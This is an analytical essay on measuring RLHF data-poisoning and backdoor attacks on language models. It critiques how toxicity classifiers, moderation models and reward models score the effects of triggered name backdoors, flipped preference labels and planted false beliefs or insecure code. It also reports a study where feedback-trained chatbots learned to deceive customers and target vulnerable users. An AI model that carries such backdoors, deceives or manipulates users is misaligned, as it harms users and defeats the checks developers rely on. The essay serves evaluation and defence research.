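Counting the replies that score above a cut-off can also mislead. With a cut-off of 0.5, if poisoning raised every reply's score from 0.05 to 0.45, the count would stay at zero even though the average rose by 0.40. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 would take the count from zero to every reply, though no reader would notice the change. Reporting both the count and the average exposes either problem, and a histogram of the scores is better still.

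### What the controls add

For three smaller models, Chen and colleagues trained the controls that Llama 2 lacks. The models are versions of GPT-Neo, an open replication of GPT-3. One control model trained only on clean prompts, and another trained on randomly chosen prompts containing the name. The training prompts came from either RealToxicityPrompts, using only its least toxic tenth, or DailyDialogue, a collection of everyday conversations. Subtracting the average toxicity without the name from the average with it gives the effect of the name in each model:

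| Model and training prompts | Clean | Random | Selection | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B, RealToxicityPrompts | −0.017 | +0.015 | +0.023 | +0.142 |
| 2.7B, DailyDialogue | −0.110 | −0.023 | +0.083 | +0.085 |
| 1.3B, RealToxicityPrompts | −0.002 | −0.078 | +0.086 | +0.086 |
| 1.3B, DailyDialogue | −0.056 | −0.059 | +0.027 | +0.051 |
| 125M, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.000 | −0.032 | +0.011 | +0.029 |
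| 125M, DailyDialogue | +0.097 | −0.023 | −0.003 | +0.125 |

The generation attack scores higher than both controls in all six rows, and this consistency is better evidence than the single large number for Llama 2. It is also evidence that the scorer isn't merely reacting to a politician's name in the replies, a known error in toxicity classifiers, since the name mostly lowers the control models' scores.

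The last row shows why the clean control is necessary. The name raises the poisoned model's toxicity from 0.118 to 0.243, but it also raises toxicity from 0.125 to 0.222 in the model trained without poison. Most of the increase would therefore have happened without the attack, which accounts for only the remaining 0.028.

A difference that small may be noise. The untouched 125M model appears in the results twice, once beside each set of training prompts, although it had trained on neither. Its scores should be the same both times, but they are 0.265 and 0.197 the first time and 0.223 and 0.144 the second. Chen and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy of 0.04 to 0.05. If it reflects ordinary variation between tests, only the effects in the larger models clearly exceed it.

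The same caution applies to the results by victim reward model, which come from the 125M model trained on DailyDialogue. With the name present, the average toxicity was:

| Victim's reward model | Random prompts | Generation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.169 | 0.243 |
| Toxic comments | 0.130 | 0.191 |
| Sentiment | 0.151 | 0.175 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack works universally across reward models. Scores rose with all three, but the gain of 0.024 with the sentiment classifier is smaller than the unexplained discrepancy, and the selection attack slightly lowered toxicity with that classifier. All three reward models are small public classifiers, so applying this conclusion to a commercial developer's reward model is an inference.

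Even the ranking of the two attacks depends on which measure is used. In a test of the 2.7B model, averaged over three poisoning rates, the generation attack produced higher toxicity on prompts with the name (0.291 against 0.273), but the selection attack produced a larger increase over prompts without the name (0.117 against 0.055). An attacker who cares only about toxic output would prefer the generation attack, while one who worries about detection might prefer the selection attack.

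Chen and colleagues print example replies but report no human ratings. The controls make it likely that the generation attack ties some extra toxicity to the name in the larger models. The controls don't establish how many replies a person would call toxic, or whether the effect on Llama 2 would be as large in a second run.

### A moderation model as evidence of stealth

An attacker may want something other than harmful replies. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who flips preference labels so that the trained model gives longer answers, which cost more where providers charge by the token. A program can measure the attack's success by counting tokens, without a classifier. The study used a classifier to check that the model had stayed safe, since a developer would probably notice if it hadn't.

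Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO on a public safety dataset and flipped 5% of the preference labels. They checked safety with Beaver-Dam-7B, a moderation model that rated each question and answer in 14 categories of harm, and counted an answer as harmful if its highest category score exceeded 0.5. They also scored the answers for safety with a clean reward model and reported the average. The table compares their attack, RankPoison, with random flips among the pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer.

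| Training data | Average length in tokens | Clean reward | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 63.1 | 2.54 | 7.41% |
| Random flips | 73.5 | 2.26 | 13.65% |
| RankPoison | 85.6 | 2.69 | 9.90% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that RankPoison maintains good safety performance. The poisoned model scores slightly better than the unpoisoned one on the clean reward model, but it gives a third more harmful answers according to the moderation model. The two measures also disagree for a 13-billion-parameter model, where the share of harmful answers rises from 4.71% to 5.37% along with the reward, and for the 7B model when it samples its answers at random instead of using greedy decoding. On a second dataset, the share of harmful answers stays level and the reward rises.

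Both measurements can be right. Suppose, as an invented example, that a harmful answer scores 5 points lower than a harmless one. An extra 2.5% of harmful answers then lowers the average reward by about 0.13. If the other 90% of answers each gain 0.3 points, perhaps because they are longer and more emphatic refusals, the average rises by 0.27, for a net gain close to the reported 0.15. In one printed example that fits this account, the unpoisoned model takes 46 tokens to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and the poisoned model takes 127 tokens to refuse with much the same warnings. The average reward can rise in this way even as harmful answers become more common, and their frequency matters more for a safety check.

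Harm that the classifier misses would make an attack on safety seem weaker, but here it makes the attack seem stealthier. To see by how much, let $s$ be the classifier's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers it flags, and $c$ its specificity, the share of harmless answers it leaves unflagged. If these rates are the same for both models, the difference in flagged answers, $\Delta f$, relates to the true difference in harmful answers, $\Delta h$, by

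$$\Delta f = (s + c - 1)\,\Delta h$$

A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.97 (invented figures) would shrink every difference to 57% of its true size. The measured rise of 2.5 percentage points would then correspond to a true rise of about 4.4 points.

The error rates may differ between the two models, though. Longer answers give a moderation model more text that it could wrongly flag, so some of the additional flags could be false alarms. Length can't explain all of them, since random flips led to shorter answers than RankPoison but many more flags. Taking the highest of 14 scores also makes false alarms more likely. If each category wrongly exceeded 0.5 for one harmless answer in 200, independently of the rest, nearly 7% of harmless answers would be flagged. The unpoisoned model's total is 7.41%, so it would have been worth checking a few dozen flagged answers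 by hand.

In a second experiment, the attacker wants longer answers only to questions with "How". To stay stealthy, the poisoned model must behave normally on all other questions, but the share of harmful answers to those questions rose from 8.49% to 14.26%. The average clean reward fell from 2.32 to 2.02, so this time both scorers indicate a loss of safety. Wang and colleagues point out that RankPoison does less harm than random flips, which led to 19.60% harmful answers. That comparison shows that their selection method helps, but a developer looking for signs of poisoning would compare the model with a clean one.

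The corrupted reward model's ranking accuracy did not reveal this. On questions without "How", the model ranked the safer answer first in 70.09% of test pairs, compared with 69.72% for the clean reward model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better ranking accuracy in a reward model doesn't necessarily lead to a safer policy.

They also asked GPT-4 to judge success and stealth together, by checking whether an answer was both longer than the unpoisoned model's and equally harmless. RankPoison met both conditions in 47.77% of cases and random flips in 31.89%. A joint measure is useful because separate totals can't show whether the longer answers are the harmless ones. By token count alone, 73.10% of RankPoison's answers were longer, so the joint requirement removes a good part of the apparent success. However, some of the gap may come from GPT-4 misjudging length. A program could have counted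 the tokens, leaving GPT-4 to judge only harm.

### A sentiment classifier with a hand check

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared its classifier with human labels, which neither study above reports doing. An attacker adds preference pairs to a public dataset so that the trained model will mention a chosen entity, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone. The attack uses no trigger. The victim, the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 XXL, writes 32 replies to each prompt, then trains on the reply that the poisoned reward model scores highest. This cycle runs three times.

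A program finds the replies that name the entity. PaLM 2, a Google language model, then decides whether each one is positive, neutral or negative about it. Baumgärtner and colleagues labelled 480 of the trained models' replies by hand, five for each combination of dataset, training stage, entity and tone, and measured how often PaLM 2 agreed:

| Dataset | Positive target | Negative target |
|---|---|---|
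| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reddit questions and answers | 95.8% | 91.7% |

Overall agreement was 90.2%, but it was 94.2% on the poisoned training replies, which PaLM 2 had itself written. Checking only the training text would therefore have overstated agreement, particularly for negative replies on the Anthropic data. Each table cell covers 120 replies, so the 80.0% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

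PaLM 2's accuracy of 80% makes some of the results hard to interpret. After three rounds on the Anthropic data, the model poisoned against Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, mentioned it in 99.8% of replies, and PaLM 2 classified 75.2% of all replies as negative mentions. Classifier error could explain most of the gap between those figures, because if every mention were negative and PaLM 2 recognised 80% of them, the measured figure would be about 80%. The five labelled replies for that model and stage are too few to show how often the attack failed to make the mention negative.

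This uncertainty does not change the main conclusion. Baumgärtner and colleagues count an attack as successful if the share of replies that mention the entity with the intended sentiment grows over the rounds and ends at 10% or more. Of the 24 attacks, 18 succeeded, most of them exceeding 10% by a wide margin. Only one success seems vulnerable to labelling errors, the negative attack on Coca-Cola with the Anthropic data, which ended at 11.2%. The model mentioned Coca-Cola in 12.9% of replies, and if PaLM 2 wrongly labelled a fifth of those as negative, the true figure would be below 10%.

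The selection of replies may matter more than the sentiment labels. Baumgärtner and colleagues sample replies from the model and score the one that the poisoned reward model ranks highest. When a clean reward model chose from the same samples after the first round, it picked few replies that mentioned the entity, even though such replies existed. It did not pick them often until they made up most of the samples. The early percentages therefore depend on both the model and the poisoned reward model, and they may overstate how often a user who receives a single reply would see the entity.

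The attack is again harder to detect in the reward model than in the policy. As in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the poisoned reward models rank ordinary preference pairs about as accurately as clean ones, with roughly 72% accuracy on both datasets. But 99.9% of the trained policy's replies to test prompts from the Anthropic data contain praise for Pfizer, which any developer who read them would notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive.

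### A distribution without a threshold

Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, used a classifier to carry out the attack, not to measure its effect. They imagine a developer who wants to reduce hate speech and gives a preference dataset to a training platform that an attacker controls. A DistilBERT classifier inside the platform finds the pairs that involve hate speech, and the platform flips the labels on some or all of them. In the experiment, a quarter of the 6,192 pairs involved hate speech, and the attacked models were three sizes of GPT-2, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

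Entezami and Naseh took 1,284 prompts, many of them likely to draw hateful replies, and had a clean reward model rate the replies. They plotted the ratings as one curve for each share of flipped labels, without setting a cut-off or computing a success rate. Unlike an average, the curves show whether all the replies got slightly worse or a few got much worse. However, they don't show how many replies contain hate speech or how serious a given shift is.

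Entezami and Naseh treat a larger shift in rewards away from those of the cleanly trained model as greater misalignment. Rewards mostly fall when the platform flips all the targeted labels, which fits that reading. In the largest GPT-2 model, however, they cluster near zero, and Entezami and Naseh describe the replies as lower in quality. Dull or incoherent replies might produce this pattern without being hateful. Running a toxicity classifier from outside the experiment on the same replies could have shown whether the model had become hateful or worse at writing.

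The scorer is also weak. The clean reward models agree with human preferences on about 66% of test pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and flipping every targeted label lowers agreement only to 59% for DistilBERT and 63% for GPT-2. A shift in the average score over many replies can still be real, provided the errors don't favour one model's style over another's. Entezami and Naseh saw similar shifts when they repeated the scoring with a second reward model, which is some evidence that the shifts are real, although both reward models learned from the same preferences. They consider a large human evaluation more reliable.

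## What do toxicity classifiers measure, and where do they go wrong?

Most poisoning attacks aim for a model that helps with harmful requests, and that help can be polite. Suppose someone asks two chatbots how to get into an ex-partner's email account. One replies with a courteous numbered guide, and the other replies, "No, you creep, get lost." A toxicity classifier would score the guide near 0 and the refusal near 1, so a study that relied on those scores would record the model that helped as safe and the one that refused as poisoned.

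### What the score stands for

Toxicity classifiers make some errors because their input lacks context. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective API scores a short text without the speaker, the target or the earlier conversation. In a poisoning study, the missing context includes the user's request. The reply "Sure, do it tonight" gets the same score whether the user asked about watering the plants or hurting the neighbour's dog.

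Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but its instructions let annotators apply the label when only one of these is true. It is also doubtful that toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there.

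A score of 0.7 does not mean that a text has a 70% chance of being toxic, because that chance depends on how common toxic texts are in the collection. Jigsaw normalises the scores against a dataset in which half the texts are toxic, a much higher share than in ordinary conversation. Suppose that 70% of the texts that score 0.7 in such a dataset are toxic. In a collection where 8% of all texts are toxic, about the share in Civil Comments, only 17% of the texts with that score would be toxic. For a chatbot with 1% toxic replies, it would be about 2%. A score of 0.7 is therefore more likely to be a false alarm for a clean model than for a badly poisoned one.

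### Damage without abuse

Some attacks do damage without any offensive language. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the replies, as any chatbot user can. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, a tenth of which came from the attacker. The attacker wanted the model to believe in an invented animal called a wag, to repeat fake financial news, or to write code that skips a security check on web connections.

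| Target | False or insecure option chosen in multiple choice | Open-ended replies |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% (5% before the attack) | No effect at this dose |
| Fake financial news | 80.7% (34% without poison) | No effect at this dose |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

A toxicity classifier would very probably rate all three models as non-toxic, because neither a false report that a stock index has fallen 9% nor a line of insecure code contains anything rude. Hillel and colleagues instead had GPT-4o judge the open-ended replies, and for code they also checked whether the insecure setting was present. Their manual reviews agreed with GPT-4o in every case, though they had used earlier disagreements to improve its instructions.

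The results also depended on the test format. For the animal and the news, the model preferred the false option on multiple-choice questions but went back to its original answers when it wrote freely. In a preliminary run with 10,000 pieces of feedback, half of them poisoned, false content appeared in 16% of open-ended replies. Anyone who read only the multiple-choice results would wrongly conclude that the model was spreading fake news at the lower dose.

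*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* includes a direct test with a toxicity benchmark. With no attacker involved, the researchers trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded bad advice. The trained models encouraged drug use in a therapy setting and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the conversations showed a steep rise in harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such behaviour, the models learned to direct it at those users and treated the rest normally.

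Scores on a standard toxicity benchmark hardly changed. They rose slightly in two settings where every user was exploitable and stayed the same in the booking setting and in a therapy setting with mixed users. When the researchers added training data meant to make the model harmless in another run, toxicity scores fell, but the harmful advice continued.

The experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations for the flat scores. The model may have given bad advice that wasn't abusive, leaving the classifier nothing to detect. Or the model may have behaved well because the benchmark prompts lacked the cues that identify a vulnerable user, which worked much like a backdoor trigger. In that case, even a perfect scorer would have found nothing. One of the researchers guessed, in reply to a reader, that adding the cues would raise the toxicity and sycophancy scores considerably. Until someone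 tests this, the result is better evidence that the prompts were poorly chosen than that the classifier failed.

### What moderation models add

A moderation model also reads the request, so it can flag a polite guide that answers a harmful request and pass a rude refusal. Reading the request doesn't help with the wag example, because a false belief about an imaginary animal is unlikely to be on any list of harms.

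Classifiers detect even the harms on their lists unevenly. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from safety policies in several fields, found that performance varied widely across risk categories and that models often missed unsafe intent in subtle or borderline cases. An attack could therefore look weak because its target falls in a poorly covered category. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports F1 scores below 30% for some existing models on a detailed set of categories. F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The developers of a competing model, Roblox Guard, built this benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap.

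Some moderation models accept a written policy, but describing the attack's target in it may do less to close such gaps than researchers expect. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 general and safety-specific models as judges of safety in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. The models could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as unsafe.

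### False alarms and misses on ordinary text

Attacks that do aim for abuse are closer to what toxicity classifiers were built to detect, but the classifiers still make errors. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" were rated toxic because they named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that Perspective relies on surface features such as identity terms, and report that it disproportionately flags LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs.

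*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) describes a way to look for this error. The researchers wrote 33 template sentences with a range of toxicity scores, replaced the word "person" in each with another term and recorded how the score changed. A highly offensive word should raise the score of every sentence. Looking at each sentence separately let them distinguish such words from terms that affect only some sentences, a difference that an average would hide.

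Sentiment tools have a similar weakness. *Automated Ableism* (2023) found that adding disability terms to a sentence lowered its sentiment score by 0.25 in VADER and 0.21 in TextBlob, two common tools. If poisoning makes a model mention a group more often, a toxicity classifier or sentiment tool could indicate more hostility even when the replies contain none.

Dialect also causes false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, as do classifiers from academic research. They could not trace the cause because Jigsaw has not documented who labelled the comments or how. A poisoned model that had only picked up a more colloquial style might therefore score as more toxic. Scores can also be too high or too low depending on the language. Hartmann and colleagues cite Nogara and colleagues (2025), who found that German text scored higher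 than comparable text in other languages, and Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in whose work an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Judging by these scores, an attack that made a model produce Hindi insults would raise its measured toxicity very little.

Veiled hostility is easy to miss in any language. Gervais and colleagues (2025), also cited by Hartmann and colleagues, compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. The best F1 at any cut-off was 0.33. A classifier would get that score if it caught every uncivil tweet but four in five of its flags were wrong, or if it caught a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were right. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, since incivility isn't quite the same as toxicity. Coded abuse is even harder to detect because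 recognising it takes background knowledge, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech.

Perspective also tends to make the opposite error, labeling counterspeech as hateful when it quotes abuse in order to condemn it. This could matter in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where every test prompt was a toxic comment. A model that repeated the insult and objected to it might be scored as more toxic than one that changed the subject.

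Short or unfinished text gives a classifier little context. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) lists fragments that Perspective once gave high toxicity scores. "Ajay Singh's mother Jagmato Devi, a Janata" and "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" both scored 0.84, but a later version gave them 0.01 and 0.11. In long texts, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation, so an insult after that point would not affect the score.

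### When the trigger is a famous name

Some attacks use a name, such as a politician's, as the trigger. The reply to a prompt containing the name will probably mention it too, while the reply to the same prompt without the name probably won't. The two texts the classifier scores then differ in the name as well as in whatever the poison has changed.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, measured how much changing only a name affects a comment's toxicity score. Their toxicity model gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" 0.69. They also took 1,000 real comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. For a typical comment, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.10 to 0.12. On Reddit comments, some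 names raised the average score by more than 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02, with politicians and actors tending to score higher than musicians and athletes.

These shifts are small, but many comments score close to the cut-off. Prabhakaran and colleagues looked at comments that counted as toxic in at least one version, with the pronoun or with the name. Depending on the cut-off, 10% to 40% of them counted as toxic in only one version. The name also changed the scores of mild comments more than those of highly toxic ones, so much of the distortion falls on harmless replies, which make up most of what a clean model writes.

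A shift of 0.03 is too small to explain Chen and colleagues' largest result for Llama 2, where the politician's name raised average toxicity by 0.176. It is about the size of the two smallest increases in the same experiment, 0.013 and 0.029, though the comparison is rough because Chen and colleagues used a different classifier. Testing a clean model on the same prompts is one check, as their smaller models showed. Researchers can also replace the politician's name in the replies with a neutral one before scoring them, or average the scores over many names, as Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest. Changing the name fails when the name itself is the insult, as in a comparison with Hitler.

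### A scorer that changes

All of these errors can also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers or a public record of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to draw toxic text from language models. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same openings in February 2023, the number with a score above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (their text gives 49%). The average score had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19.

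The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 language models at different times. Rescoring their stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was only about six months old, changed the share of toxic outputs for 13 models and moved 24 models in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, went from 35th place to 23rd.

In a poisoning study, such an update could create an apparent effect or hide a real one. If researchers had scored a clean model in 2020 and its poisoned version in 2023, a real increase of 0.10 in average toxicity could have gone undetected. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the generated text with the date of scoring, and to rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones.

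That advice will be impossible to follow with Perspective once the service closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will preserve a record of how it behaved but can't be used to score new replies from poisoned models.

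The replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, treats profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Researchers can avoid silent updates by downloading a classifier and recording the version, but the classifier will still make errors.

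### Moderation models under changes of style

A moderation model with fixed weights can give different verdicts on the same harmful content when the wording changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four such models on 100 replies, half of them harmful according to human labels. Another language model rewrote the replies as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the rewritten versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had preserved the harm. In a separate test, the researchers left the replies unchanged and placed harmless answers before and after them. The table gives the share of harmful replies each model missed.

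| Model | Original replies | Rewritten as stories | Surrounded by harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

With 50 harmful replies, each miss adds 2 percentage points to the miss rate, so WildGuard's increase on stories represents only five replies. But WildGuard missed all 50 of the surrounded replies, even though it had been the most accurate of the four models on the original replies. Good results on a standard test are therefore a poor guide to how a classifier handles unusual text. Bullet points, by contrast, slightly improved every model's accuracy.

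This matters for poisoning because a trigger can change a model's style along with its content. Suppose that 20% of a model's ordinary replies are harmful, and that a trigger raises this to 40% but also makes the model answer in stories. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flags 22% of harmless replies in their original form and 14% of harmless stories. With these error rates, it would flag 35% of the ordinary replies and 34% of the triggered ones, so the study would report no effect even though the attack had doubled the rate of harmful replies.

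*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) also found that verdicts flipped when text was rewritten in styles from legalese to pirate talk, and that training on paraphrases made the flips less common. Everyday rewording may be a smaller problem. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording English text changed verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo condition did. That figure pools six kinds of rewording, which could dilute a large effect from one of them. Quite possibly, most rewording makes little difference but turning an answer into a story still defeats some models.

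Text produced under attack seems harder to judge than restyled text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies that four open models gave to harmful requests, mostly under jailbreak attacks, which use prompts written to get past a model's refusals. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT had flagged every reply as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies, but its other figures fit the counts.) On a balanced subset, four other safety classifiers did little better than chance, and moving the cut-off would not have fixed this. For replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier called JailJudge had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, depending on the attack.

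The title somewhat overstates the case. The researchers labelled only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so their sample left out the plain refusals that any classifier gets right and kept the harmless replies that StrongREJECT had already misclassified. Accuracy would be higher on everything the models wrote. False alarms can still badly inflate a success rate, particularly when an attack gets many attempts. The study's Best-of-N attack made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Over that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand would almost certainly report a false success. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. A poisoning study that takes one reply per prompt avoids this source of inflation.

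### Where a fixed classifier works well

Toxicity classifiers can still be useful for poisoning research despite these faults. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that the volume of criticism doesn't mean it is worse than closed tools that nobody can inspect. In real-world tests of hate speech detection, Perspective performed poorly but beat academic models.

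A downloaded classifier is also inexpensive to run and will give the same text the same score next year, which neither a panel of raters nor a commercial service can guarantee. Many errors matter less when a study compares a clean and a poisoned model on the same prompts, because false positives that occur equally often in both cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights reported alongside them.

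Toxicity classifiers are best suited to attacks whose stated goal is abusive language, as in Chen and colleagues' study. If the model responds to the trigger with polite but dangerous instructions, such an attack has failed, so a score near 0 is correct.

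## How reliable is a reward model's score as a measure of harm?

A reward model scores a reply in light of the request, so it can give a low score to polite help with a burglary that a toxicity classifier would pass. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested this on 1,183 prompts, each with one safe and one unsafe reply. Five leading open reward models scored the safe reply higher in 84% to 92% of cases (chance is 50%). That is good accuracy for choosing between two replies, but poisoning studies need more than correct rankings, because they average scores over hundreds of replies and treat the difference between two averages as the size of an attack's effect.

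### Scores without a zero

Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, a constant $c(x)$ added to the score of every reply to prompt $x$ drops out:

$$\big[r(x,y_1)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_2)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

More preference data would therefore not help settle which choice of $c(x)$ is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves this and calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device".

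Different reward models score on very different scales. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Over the tokens that the models shared, the average score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another. A score of −5 would therefore be well above average for the first model and well below average for the second.

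Poisoning studies can avoid the problem by comparing replies to the same prompt. Let $y_i$ be the model's reply to prompt $x_i$, and $y_i^{t}$ its reply when the prompt also contains the trigger $t$. If the researcher scores both against $x_i$, the constant cancels in the difference

$$d_i = r(x_i,y_i)-r(x_i,y_i^{t})$$

If the trigger stays in the prompt during scoring, the difference gains an extra term, $c(x_i)-c(x_i+t)$, of unknown size. Suppose the trigger is the word "marigold" and its presence in a prompt lowers every score by 2 points. A model that gave identical replies with and without the trigger would still show a 2-point gap on every prompt, and adding more prompts would not reduce it. This is why Rando and Tramèr remove the trigger before scoring.

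The difference between two average rewards is also safe to use if both averages cover the same prompts, because the constants then contribute equally to each average. Histograms of the rewards, which several studies rely on, are less reliable. If $c(x)$ varies by 10 points between prompts and the trigger lowers every reply's score by 1 point, the two histograms will overlap almost completely, even though every reply has become worse. A histogram of $d_i$ would show the effect clearly.

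In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) removed the free constant in the reward model's scores during training by adding a small penalty, $\eta\,(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-))^2$, that pulls the average score of each training pair towards zero. A score of zero then means roughly halfway between the two replies that the annotator saw, so a reply that scores zero is still harmful if both of those were. They also note that reward models trained on labels for single texts, such as toxicity labels, don't have this free constant.

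### From a gap to a probability

For one of their attacks, Sanderson and colleagues report an average reward of 1.14 without the trigger and −5.23 with it, a gap of 6.37 points. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into

$$\sigma(6.37)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-6.37}}\approx 0.998$$

The formula gives the probability that people would prefer one reply to another for the same prompt, so the 99.8% is not the chance that a triggered reply is harmful. People can strongly prefer one of two replies even when both are harmless or both are harmful.

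People may also prefer answers that are unsafe. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared preference with safety for answers to clinical questions, with harmlessness rated from −2 to +2. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B had a Bradley-Terry preference score of 0.82, yet 18% of the harmlessness ratings for its answers were −1 or lower. The models did not all face the same tasks, so the figures can't rank them, but they show that a model can have a positive preference score and still fail often on safety. The Anthropic data used in most of the poisoning studies have an advantage here, because the annotators chose the less harmful reply.

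Even as a preference probability, 0.998 is doubtful, because it is calculated from the average gap of 6.37 and can differ from the average of the probabilities for each prompt. If half the prompts had a gap of 12.74 points and the other half had none, the average gap would still be 6.37, but people would prefer the untriggered reply only 75% of the time.

The reward model must also be calibrated, which means that when it assigns a probability of 90% to a choice, people make that choice 90% of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the common measure, expected calibration error. Researchers sort test pairs into bins by predicted probability, compare the prediction in each bin with people's choices, and average the differences. A poorly calibrated model can often be corrected afterwards. *WildReward* (2026) converts a raw gap $\Delta$ into $\sigma(a\Delta+b)$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted on half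 of a benchmark's pairs. On the other half, the remaining calibration error was 2.76%. If such a fit gave $a=0.3$ and $b=0$ (invented values), a gap of 6.37 would correspond to a probability of 87%.

A reward model can have a low calibration error on ordinary pairs and still be miscalibrated at a gap as large as 6.37. Rando and Tramèr's model ranks about 73% of pairs correctly. If a model with that accuracy is calibrated, its typical gap is around 1 point, since $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so few of the pairs available for checking calibration would have a gap of more than 6 points. Also, if annotators accidentally pick the wrong reply 2% of the time, no recorded preference rate can be expected to exceed 98%. The gap is still good evidence of a strong preference, but it is not a precise probability.

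A one-point difference in score may also mean different things on different prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 replies to each of ten prompts, then compared the scores with the replies' ranks. On most prompts, the scores were far from evenly spread over the ranks, and the unevenness varied by prompt. A few prompts with widely spread scores could therefore dominate an average gap. Researchers can guard against this by also reporting the share of prompts on which the triggered reply scored lower, which gives every prompt equal weight.

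### Errors that averaging does and doesn't remove

A scorer that ranks a quarter of pairs wrongly sounds too crude to measure anything. Whether it is depends on how the errors are distributed. The measured gap on one prompt can be written as

$$d_i=\delta_i+b+\varepsilon_i$$

where $\delta_i$ is the gap that an error-free scorer would give, $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative, and $b$ is a systematic error common to all prompts. When researchers average over $n$ independent prompts, the random part shrinks to about $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a single random error. With $s=3$ points and 224 prompts, it would be 0.2 points, and with ten times as many prompts it would be 0.06. The systematic error $b$ would not shrink at all.

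If the errors are random, 73% accuracy is more than enough. Suppose the triggered reply is worse on all 224 prompts and the scorer has an independent 73% chance of ranking each pair correctly. It would then score the triggered reply lower on about 164 prompts. If the trigger had no effect, the expected number would be 112, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the two cases would be easy to tell apart. But if the scorer's mistakes come from a preference for long replies and the trigger also changes the length, the errors would mostly point in the same direction, and the study could report a precise but wrong result.

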